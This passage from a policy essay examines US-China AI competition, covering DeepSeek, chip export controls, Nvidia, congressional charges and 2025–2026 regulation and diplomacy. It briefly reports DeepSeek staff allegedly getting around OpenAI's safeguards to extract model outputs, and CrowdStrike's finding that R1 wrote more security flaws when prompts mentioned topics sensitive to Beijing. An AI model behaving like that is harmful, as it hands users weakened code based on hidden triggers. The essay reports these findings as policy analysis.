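With 2,048 H20s instead of the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used, training would have taken more than a year instead of two months. The delay would probably have been shorter than this suggests, because V3 used less than a quarter of the H800's processing power, and a slower chip would have spent less time waiting for data. DeepSeek could also have finished in two months with about 13,700 H20s, fewer than half the number SemiAnalysis thinks it had. Better rules in 2022 would have made V3 slower or more expensive to train, but might well not have stopped DeepSeek from training it.

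In July 2024, half a year before R1, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese publication that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In the same interview, which ChinaTalk translated, he estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He said they needed twice as much because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they learned less from the same data. DeepSeek was trying to close both gaps.

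Liang's complaint is good evidence that the controls were hurting DeepSeek by 2024, since he was speaking to a Chinese audience and had little to gain from exaggerating. It is less clear whether the shortage also made DeepSeek more inventive. Dario Amodei of Anthropic denied that the shortage was the main cause, arguing that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than American companies. V3's design made communication between chips more efficient, which suggests that the controls at least influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on.

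### Amodei's case for tighter controls

Amodei thought R1 made the controls more important. Since companies would put the savings from efficient training into better models, each chip would become more valuable. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He expected American companies to have that many. If Chinese companies did too, both countries would have powerful AI, and China might devote more of it to military uses and eventually take the lead. If they didn't, the United States and its allies would be ahead, possibly for a long time, because their AI could help them build better AI.

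He did not think DeepSeek's chips showed that export controls were hopeless, because the controls were never meant to keep China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. Smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade, he wrote, but would struggle to hide $100 billion. He wanted the government to ban the H20 as well.

This argument holds only if the number of chips remains decisive and China cannot make enough good ones itself. CSIS shared Amodei's conclusion but was less confident. It thought the controls could at best slow China down, and only if the United States prevented large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC from offering a real alternative to Nvidia. Both would be extremely difficult. In February 2025, at a meeting that Liang also attended, Huawei's founder told President Xi Jinping that he was now less worried about the supply of advanced chips. He said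 he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028.

### Nvidia's case against controls

Nvidia cited Huawei's progress to argue for selling more chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in May 2025 that China already had AI, and that the question was whether it would run on American chips. He argued that shutting Nvidia out of the Chinese market would protect Chinese chipmakers from competition until they were strong enough to compete abroad. White House adviser David Sacks similarly blamed overly strict export rules for helping Huawei and other Chinese companies narrow the gap with American chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*.

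Nvidia called DeepSeek's work "fully export control compliant". It said that its own sales followed the government's directions "to the letter" and that the company strengthened national security by creating jobs and tax revenue.

The company had billions of dollars at stake, and its account of Huawei leaves out part of the history. China had been trying to make its own advanced chips for decades, as The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* points out, so the controls sped up an existing effort. Huawei was also still well behind, and DeepSeek's own researchers found that Huawei's best chip performed about 60 percent as well as an H100, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

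Nvidia had a stronger argument about dependence. Chinese engineers write their programs for Nvidia's software, and they would have to redo much of that work to switch to Huawei's chips. Many won't switch as long as they can buy Nvidia's. But this dependence gives Washington power over China only if Washington is willing to cut off the supply at some point, which Nvidia opposed.

### The decisions of 2025

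The Trump administration acted on both arguments within nine months. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company would need a license to sell its H20 chip to China. The official reason was that the chips might go into a Chinese supercomputer, directly or through a middleman. Nvidia said the decision would cost it $5.5 billion that quarter (Huot-Marchand, 2025, *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*).

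Several people had called for tighter limits on chips like the H20 because of R1. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* argued that DeepSeek had learned to make up for these chips' weaknesses, so the government had to lower its limits on what could be exported. It also called for stopping Chinese companies from renting banned chips abroad, which required a new law. A bill to do this had passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The government didn't mention DeepSeek when it explained the H20 decision, though R1 had made the chip much more prominent in Washington.

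In May the Commerce Department announced that it would repeal Biden's rule on worldwide chip sales, two days before companies had to start complying. The rule would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, including about 150 countries in a middle tier. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies had wanted the limits to stop chips reaching China through third countries, but the administration was more worried that those countries would turn to Chinese suppliers.

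The H20 restriction lasted three months. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade agreement under which China would supply rare-earth magnets. The following week, the AI Action Plan called for stricter enforcement of the remaining controls. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, while Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

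President Trump went further on December 8, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25 percent. He said this would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers while protecting national security, since Nvidia's newest chips would remain off limits. He also criticized Biden for making companies build weakened chips that nobody wanted.

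The H200 is similar to the H100 but has faster memory, and CFR judged it far better for training AI than any other chip then available in China. R1 had alarmed Washington earlier in 2025, but by the end of the year the US government was willing to let China buy a better chip than the one DeepSeek had used to train the model.

### Nvidia's work with DeepSeek

In January 2026, the Commerce Department turned Trump's announcement into a rule. Exporters had to certify that the chips would not be used for military purposes, and buyers could not let the military or security services use them remotely. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), urged Lutnick to enforce these conditions even if that effectively stopped all H200 sales to China (House Select Committee on the CCP (2026)). Trump and Moolenaar both said they wanted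 America to win the AI race.

Moolenaar based his case on documents that Nvidia had given the committee. They showed that Nvidia engineers had helped DeepSeek train models more efficiently on H800s, and that the company had considered offering DeepSeek's model to its business customers. DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist at the time, and Nvidia treated it as an ordinary civilian company. Later reports described Chinese military hospitals and mobilization offices using DeepSeek's models. Moolenaar argued that if Nvidia could not foresee this, no exporter could honestly certify that a Chinese customer had nothing to do with the military.

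The example supports his conclusion less than it seems to. He quoted internal Nvidia reporting that V3 had needed only 2.788 million chip-hours, but DeepSeek had published the same number itself, and it doesn't show how much Nvidia's help contributed. Military use of DeepSeek's models also doesn't show that DeepSeek works for the military. Anyone can download R1, so a Chinese or American military hospital could run it without the company's involvement.

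### The Select Committee's charges

The House Select Committee on the CCP published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, its main case against DeepSeek, on April 16, 2025, the day after the H20 restriction became public. The report opens with an unnamed American AI executive's estimate that the US lead was closer to three months than 18. The committee used this estimate to argue for broader export controls and action against Chinese models, while Sacks had used a very similar one to argue against regulating AI.

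The House Select Committee on the CCP worded its claim about chips carefully, writing that DeepSeek "reportedly utilizes tens of thousands of chips that are currently restricted". By then "currently restricted" included the H20, which Nvidia had been free to sell until that month, and the H800, which it had sold legally until 2023. On SemiAnalysis's figures, these two make up 40,000 of the 50,000 newer chips. Nine days later the committee was less careful, writing in its weekly newsletter, *The Select* (2025), that DeepSeek had acquired "illicitly diverted" chips through shell companies and other sellers. The committee also accused Huang of ordering a chip designed to get around the controls, according to MLex's *House report says DeepSeek is national security threat* (2025). Designing a chip that stays within a legal limit is not a violation.

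Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses 'Profound' Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025) reported that the committee used corporate filings to show that DeepSeek's links to the Chinese state "are significant". DeepSeek belongs to a state-sponsored technology development zone in Hangzhou and has links to Zhejiang Lab, a state-backed research institute. But the largest sum in the report, at least $420 million, came from Liang's own hedge fund, according to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*. The filings show that DeepSeek had much more money than a typical start-up, but they are weaker evidence that the state funded it or directed its work.

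The evidence on privacy was stronger. DeepSeek's app sent chat histories, device details and typing patterns through systems connected to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company. It also left much of this data unencrypted, so criminals could intercept it. The committee acknowledged that the extent of the transfers "remains unconfirmed". Julia Stoyanovich, the New York University professor who testified at the April DeepSeek hearing, pointed out that American AI companies also collect users' data without explaining what they do with it, although they don't answer to the Chinese government.

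The charge of censorship was the easiest to check, because anyone could ask the chatbot about Taiwan. The committee found that DeepSeek suppressed or distorted 85 percent of its answers on politically sensitive subjects. Chinese law requires such censorship.

### Whether DeepSeek copied American models

The committee also called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to build its model. Its main source was OpenAI, which had "high confidence" that DeepSeek had broken its terms of use. OpenAI said that DeepSeek's employees had got around safeguards to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models, and that DeepSeek's answers resembled those of OpenAI's models in structure and phrasing. American executives told the committee that DeepSeek's staff had used false names and foreign bank accounts to buy dozens of accounts with US companies.

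V3's resemblance to OpenAI's models is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because V3 could have learned similar responses by accident from the OpenAI answers in its web data. Account records would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders couldn't examine them. Even if DeepSeek broke OpenAI's terms of use, courts had not settled whether training on another model's answers is illegal. CyberScoop noted the irony that OpenAI was defending lawsuits over its own training data.

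Even if OpenAI was right, distillation would explain only part of R1's ability, because reinforcement learning produced most of its skill in mathematics.

The US government made a much larger accusation on September 8, 2026. In a joint advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted "billions of tokens" from American frontier models since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government had probably known. Developers use distilled answers mostly in the later stages of training, where small amounts matter, so a few billion tokens could matter even though V3's initial training used 14.8 trillion.

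Supporters of stricter controls came to see distillation as another form of smuggling. In testimony to the Select Committee, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute described an "illicit campaign to acquire American AI capabilities" (Mahmood (2026)). Chip controls do little against distillation, since a company can query an American model over the internet without owning any restricted chips.

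### Bans on DeepSeek's products

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the broadest proposal on January 29, 2025, two days after the market fell. His bill would have banned Americans from trading AI technology with China, investing in Chinese AI, or doing joint research with Chinese companies. Because the ban covered imports, an American who downloaded R1's weights might have broken the law. The bill would not have stopped Chinese companies from studying the papers and open models that Americans publish.

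Governments mostly restricted DeepSeek's use by their own employees. Texas, New York and Virginia had banned it from state devices by mid-February, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed similar bans covering other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's governor gave security reasons that would apply regardless of which country leads in AI. He cited the risk that Beijing could get users' data, along with studies that had found unencrypted transmissions and weak safeguards against harmful requests (Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*).

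In December 2025 Congress banned DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, with exceptions for security work and research (AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*). A separate Senate bill would have required all executive agencies to remove DeepSeek's app and anything else High-Flyer provided (Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*).

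The Department of Homeland Security did much the same without that bill by using a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. In an order dated July 24, 2026, Secretary Markwayne Mullin told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they already had. The department did not publish the order in the Federal Register until October 20. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the notice in detail. Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception from CISA. If that period began on July 24, it ended on September 22, four weeks before the public learned of the order.

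The department's reasons concerned security, not competition. DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, where the government has broad powers to inspect companies' systems, so anything a federal employee typed into the app could reach Chinese intelligence. The order was signed before the distillation advisory came out and did not cite it. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". Private companies and individuals could still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

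The order also covered other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. The worry about servers in China doesn't apply when an American company runs a downloaded model on its own machines, but the department warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses. The best evidence for this came from the security firm CrowdStrike, which ran R1 on its own computer in 2025. R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned a subject Beijing considers sensitive, such as Uyghurs or Falun Gong. CrowdStrike could not determine why, and the effect may not have been intentional.

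Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that this part of the order is also the hardest to carry out. DeepSeek's license lets any company adapt R1 and sell the result, so an agency that buys a writing assistant or a coding tool may not know which model it runs on.

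## The argument that regulation cedes ground to China

In all of the 2025 fights, opponents of AI regulation argued that China would overtake American developers if the United States restricted them. They seldom set the argument out in full. It has five premises:

1. The US lead is small.
2. Regulation would slow US developers enough to matter.
3. China does not bind its own developers comparably.
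4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harms that regulation prevents.
5. No cheaper means would keep the lead.

If any of these assumptions is false, the argument fails or at least needs revision. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article, rejects three similar assumptions: that a head start lasts, that safety rules cause long delays, and that racing ahead without them makes a country safer.

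### The argument at its strongest

A defender does not have to show that any single rule would be ruinous. Suppose a law makes every company wait a month for tests before it releases a model. Each American model then comes out a month late, so the lead shrinks by one month and no further. A law that slows the research itself costs more the longer it lasts:

months of lead lost = fraction by which research slows × months elapsed

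If regulation slowed US developers by 10 percent, a six-month lead would be gone in five years. If Chinese developers slowed by the same fraction, the lead would not shrink, so the effect of US regulation also depends on what Beijing requires of them.

Too little regulation may also be easier to correct than too much. Congress can pass a stricter law next year, but if overregulation lets China get ahead, repealing the law may not bring the lead back. Abiri describes this as a bet that a country can win first and "tidy up later".

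The bet looks best to people who expect AI to speed up its own development. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how this might happen. AI systems could improve algorithms, chips and chip production, and each improvement would help to build better AI. A country that entered this feedback loop six months before its rival could gain an enormous advantage in that time. Rendall and his co-authors oppose racing but take this possibility seriously.

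Supporters of regulation can answer that some harms are also irreversible. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, or a virus that someone has made using the model.

### Short leads and lasting ones

The argument's best-supported premise is that the US lead is small. Estimates of how far the leading Chinese models of 2026 trailed US models ranged from about two to eight months. But if the lead is small because followers catch up quickly, the US may gain little from moving faster.

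Abiri supports this point with figures on investment and hardware. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion of private AI investment to China's $9.3 billion. Yet the gap between the two countries' best models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 that year. If these advantages did not give the United States a long lead, dropping a reporting requirement is unlikely to do so.

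MMLU scores overstate how far the models had converged, because the best ones were already close to the maximum score. Each American model loses its advantage within months, but since 2023 an American company has always had a better one by then. A government that wants to fix weaknesses in its software before an adversary's AI can find them would benefit from a six-month lead, even if that lead never grew.

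### What the rules would have cost

David Sacks, Adam Thierer and OpenAI's Chris Lehane warned that regulation would hold American companies back, but none estimated by how much.

The cost of compliance is unlikely to matter to frontier developers. Biden's order and California's SB 53 mainly required large developers to report or publish information. If a company hired 100 people at $500,000 a year each just to comply, the $50 million would be a thousandth of what OpenAI committed to compute for 2026. A start-up couldn't afford such a team, but it wouldn't need one, because neither measure's rules for large models covered a model trained with as little compute as V3.

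Delay is a more serious problem. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The leading American companies already ran such tests, and the analyst scaling01 guessed that their extra thoroughness might add about a month of delay. A legal duty delays a company only if it requires more than the company already does. Researchers can also use a finished model and start on the next one while testers examine it, so the delay mostly affects customers.

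A system of government approval could be much slower. Abiri cites the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a regulator that became faster after Congress reformed its procedures. Its median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9, but even that is longer than most estimates of the US lead in AI. If an agency took that long to review each AI model and barred its use in the meantime, opponents of regulation would have a strong case. In 2025 they often argued as if this were the proposal, though Senator Schatz told Ted Cruz's committee that nobody on his side wanted advance approval.

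Abiri's other evidence that regulation can help innovation also comes mostly from outside AI, and some of it does not support the claim. Financial start-ups in a British "sandbox", a program for trying out products under supervision, got authorization 40 percent faster than under the regulator's usual procedure. But this compares a light procedure with a heavier one, and Cruz wanted a sandbox too. In a survey that Abiri presents as early evidence about AI regulation, 57 percent of institutional investors named clear rules as the main driver of growth, but they were talking about digital assets, such as cryptocurrency. Abiri acknowledges that bad rules can be expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. The examples show that the design of a rule matters a great deal, but they can't show how much a rule on frontier AI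 would cost.

The supply of chips, electricity and researchers probably limits American developers more than safety rules do. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith named talent, capital, energy, data and compute as factors in the contest with China, and thought compute was likely to be decisive. Google had called electricity the main near-term constraint on building AI infrastructure. According to figures Abiri cites, 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied as undergraduates in China. A visa policy that kept such researchers out could easily hold American laboratories back more than a duty to publish their safety plans would.

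Vance and Cruz had pointed to Europe as a warning. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose work Abiri draws on, agrees that Europe's digital rules impose costs, especially on small firms. But she thinks shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labor markets do far more to explain why Europe trails in technology.

Defenders of the argument can reply that the costs of many cheap rules add up, particularly if 50 states write their own. This is true when the rules conflict. When they differ only in strictness, a company can often follow the strictest one everywhere, as large American companies already do with Europe's privacy law. The total cost is then closer to that of one strict law than of 50.

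### How China regulates generative AI

When Sacks wrote that China would "obviously not" restrict its AI companies, the country already had binding rules on generative AI, in some respects stricter than any in the United States. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Singer and Sheehan (2025), Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when they feel behind.

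From 2017 to early 2020, the Chinese government invested heavily in AI and regulated it little. Many officials then came to believe that China had largely caught up, partly because its companies dominated facial recognition, and the government began a broad crackdown on technology companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, introduced rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on deepfakes in January 2023. Some provisions, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce. But the rules also required companies to register their algorithms, and the CAC later adapted this registry for chatbots.

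ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed Chinese leaders that China had fallen behind, while its economy was doing badly. The CAC's first draft of a generative AI regulation, in April 2023, was still extraordinarily strict. It would have required developers to ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which was effectively impossible. Chinese scholars published objections, and companies including Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version, the Interim Measures of July 2023, was softer, though Singer and Sheehan still call its requirements "highly burdensome".

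Under these rules, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the CAC to offer a chatbot to the public in China. The agency's specialists check, among other things, how reliably the model gives acceptable answers about politically sensitive subjects. According to Abiri, Baidu had to hold back Ernie Bot for about six months while regulators completed the assessment, but most leading models got through within weeks once the paperwork was standard. Companies registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

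R1 restored Beijing's confidence, and Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of tightening by July 2025. New rules required labels on AI-generated content from September. Officials in DeepSeek's home province reportedly screened the company's potential investors and told headhunters not to recruit its staff. Some employees reportedly had to surrender their passports. However, the economy was still weak, and venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by almost half in a year, so Singer and Sheehan did not predict how far the tightening would go. If they are right about the pattern, China had more reason to regulate after R1's success, which Sacks had cited as a reason for America to deregulate.

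Sacks's claim can be repaired in two ways. China's rules mostly concern what a chatbot tells the public, so a lab can train a model and use it internally before registering anything. Censoring a model takes work, but it is different from testing whether the model can help someone build a weapon. Beijing can also relax its rules quickly, as it did in 2023 when they threatened to hold its companies back. A defender could therefore say that China regulates AI but would not let regulation make it lose the race. The events of 2023 support this, but Beijing's earlier crackdown, which nearly destroyed a for-profit tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars, showed that it will sometimes accept large economic losses for the sake of control.

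Chinese developers have also taken some safety measures. Around the time of R1's release, 16 companies announced commitments similar to those made by companies from around the world at a summit in Seoul. In October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The reduction was small compared with the gain over the previous model, which had scored 33 percent, and anyone with the weights can try to train the missing skills back in. But Moonshot chose to weaken its model in this area while it was trying to catch up with American companies.

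### What winning would mean

Politicians who want to win the AI race rarely say what winning would mean. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a military victory from an economic one. A country preparing for a war fought with AI would keep its best systems away from its rival, and from third countries that might pass them on. If it sought economic supremacy instead, it would treat AI more like oil than like nuclear weapons.

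Sacks favored an economic definition of winning, writing that it meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". Such a race has no finish line, and an American company that releases a model a month late loses some customers.

A month could matter far more if the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, could dominate all the others. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear a superintelligent system might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defense, leaving the enemy without a nuclear deterrent. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

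Other scholars doubt that the advantage would be so decisive. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such weapons even if a superintelligence designed them, and others expect spies to steal the technology before the leader gets much use from it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers.

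Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage, but argue that this is a reason not to race. A country that believes its rival is about to gain permanent military superiority has a strong reason to attack or sabotage the rival's project first. They also argue that a race would make people more likely to lose control of the system, and would endanger liberal democracy even in the winning country.

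This reasoning leaves open what the United States should do if China races anyway. American restraint would then let China win the race without removing the danger. Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States should avoid provoking it. Their advice depends heavily on their being right about China's intentions.

Even someone who fears Chinese dominance above everything else has to consider probabilities. Leaving aside ordinary compliance costs, a safety rule is worth having if

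reduction in chance of disaster × harm of disaster > increase in chance of losing the lead × harm of losing it

Suppose that losing the lead would be ten times as bad as the disaster a rule guards against. If the rule makes the disaster 2 percentage points less likely and losing the lead 0.1 points more likely, it prevents twice as much expected harm as it adds, so it is still worthwhile. Nobody knows the real numbers, and different guesses would reverse the answer. But when Cruz called losing the race "catastrophic", he addressed only the harm of losing, not how much more likely a particular state law would make it.

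### Whether China is in the same race

Academic criticism of the race framing predates DeepSeek. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that both a race and talk of one could increase the risk of conflict or lead developers to cut corners on safety. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he said the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remained one. He wrote that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win" and that almost all the people promoting the stronger versions of the story were in the West. He thought the real race to AGI was among companies based mostly in the United States. He added that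 many promoters of the China story stood to gain from investments or looser rules.

Chinese policy offers some support for this. A Transformer article based partly on later research with Ó hÉigeartaigh notes that China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to help the economy and cope with an aging population by spreading AI through ordinary industries. The government has not gathered China's computing power for one large project, as a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways, because of Beijing's priorities and the limits on their industry. Kyle Chan of Brookings lists efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

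Calling the race a "fiction" is still too strong. In 2017 Beijing set a goal of becoming a global leader in AI by 2030, and in 2023 it loosened its AI rules to help Chinese companies catch up with American companies. A leading Chinese scholar defended the looser approach in an article called "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Sacks and Cruz later made a similar argument in Washington. DeepSeek's founder wants to build AGI regardless of the government's strategy, and China's latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, mentions exploring ways to develop it. A Chinese model that is good at hacking would also endanger American networks whether or not its makers thought they were in a race.

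If the United States and China are mainly competing over adoption, state laws on AI in hiring or health care become important because they could slow down the employers and hospitals that want to use it. These laws have little effect on frontier laboratories, so the broad House moratorium makes more sense as a way to speed up adoption than as a way to keep laboratories ahead. Its supporters talked mostly about the frontier, though they could have pointed out that Chinese doctors were already using DeepSeek to help plan treatments.

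Critics also worry that talk of a race will create one. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a collection of essays from Cambridge University that makes this case. Transformer gives an example from a Shanghai conference in the summer of 2025, when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening words about "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but plausible, since American opponents of regulation likewise cited Chinese ambitions to argue against it.

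Both sides have financial backers with a stake in the debate. Andreessen's firm, a16z, paid for a website that said SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer disclosed that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, also funded think tanks that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's policy of containing Chinese AI.

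### Cheaper ways to keep the lead

A government that wants to stay ahead of China can do many things besides leaving its own companies unregulated. It can restrict chip sales, protect American models from theft and distillation, speed up power plant construction, and admit more foreign researchers. Chip controls slow China down directly without requiring Americans to give up any protection from AI.

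The Trump administration was loosening those controls while it campaigned against state laws. In December 2025, Trump approved H200 sales to China three days before he signed the order against state AI laws. That week Sacks argued that a single federal rulebook was necessary to stop China from racing ahead. In *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House*, a Bloomberg column published between the two decisions, Dave Lee (2025) wrote that China was "a useful bogeyman" until technology companies wanted to sell things there.

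Someone who accepts Sacks and Nvidia's argument for keeping China dependent on American chips can consistently support both decisions. But they would have to believe that a California safety law helps China more than shipments of better chips than DeepSeek used to train R1. Nobody in the administration offered evidence of that.

Chip controls reduce Nvidia's sales, and some experts think tighter controls could also antagonize Beijing and endanger talks about AI safety, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

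### Washington restricts its own companies

In June 2026, the Trump administration itself began to slow down American AI companies. An executive order of June 2 asked them to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The Brennan Center (2026) described the order's aim as overseeing the cybersecurity risks of these models. The order called the arrangement voluntary and said it created no licensing requirement. Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority.

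On June 8, Sacks repeated his warning that overregulation could make America lose its lead, which he now put at six to nine months, Moriarty reported. Four days later, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. It had banned foreigners from using one of them, Claude Fable 5, because of security fears.

At first it was unclear whether the government was singling out Anthropic, according to Timothy B. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a few customers vetted by the government. The company cooperated but said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the voluntary program in practice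 an involuntary approval system. In early August, the administration reportedly finalized the program's rules but did not publish them, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

These events provide real figures for how long a federal safety measure might delay a model. A full 30-day wait is between a ninth and a sixth of the lead that Sacks claimed. Anthropic's models returned on July 1, after 19 days, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Delays this long would use up only part of the lead, and they would not add up from one model to the next unless they also slowed research.

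The uncertainty may have hurt companies more than the waiting did. Without published rules, they could not know in advance which models the government would hold back or for how long. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described it as arbitrary licensing after the fact. The James Madison Institute, which favors free markets, warned that an administration able to block a model could extract concessions from its developer, as Beijing can through its registry. A published law with clear tests and a deadline would have avoided much of this, even if it had required more of companies.

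RANE, a risk analysis firm, warned that the new controls threatened to slow American innovation and "hand Chinese rivals a victory". Chinese models did come closer to American ones on some measures over the following months. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, a month after the controls began, so the controls can hardly explain its quality. K3.1 Pro's stronger results in October are more consistent with RANE's warning but don't confirm it. Most estimates of China's lag compare release dates, so if Washington delays an American model by a month, a Chinese model that later matches it appears a month closer, even if nothing has changed in the laboratories.

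The administration's conduct is also evidence about the premise that losing ground to China is worse than the harms of AI. Officials who had made that argument in 2025 decided a year later that the risk of powerful hacking tools justified holding back the best American models. Chow reported that by July, when the American lead seemed to have shrunk to weeks, people in Washington were debating how tightly to control access to those models. They had not concluded that such a small lead required removing every control.

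### Trump's talks with Xi

During his visit to Beijing in May 2026, Trump also agreed with President Xi Jinping to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. The dialogue promised to end a two-year freeze in direct contact on AI safety, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would seek ways to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", Semafor reported. Even Sacks thought the two countries might find common ground. Before the trip, he warned that Chinese models could have advanced hacking abilities within six months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*.

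In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Before their November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the meeting, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

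If two rivals both accept a safety measure, neither loses ground to the other by following it. Agreements could therefore preserve a lead with less sacrifice than deregulation. Bessent doubted that China would have held the same talks if it had been ahead. On his view, a government might want to stay ahead partly so that it can negotiate safety rules.

The agreements up to November did little to test this argument. The two governments promised to share information and keep humans involved, but neither accepted a limit on the models its companies could build. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) had recommended a modest start, with an exchange of technical practices that left out chip controls and open models. The previous talks, in Geneva in 2024, had stalled after the United States sent technical experts on AI safety and China sent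 mostly diplomats with other priorities. Trump still used the race as a reason for caution about rules. When he agreed to the alert channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.
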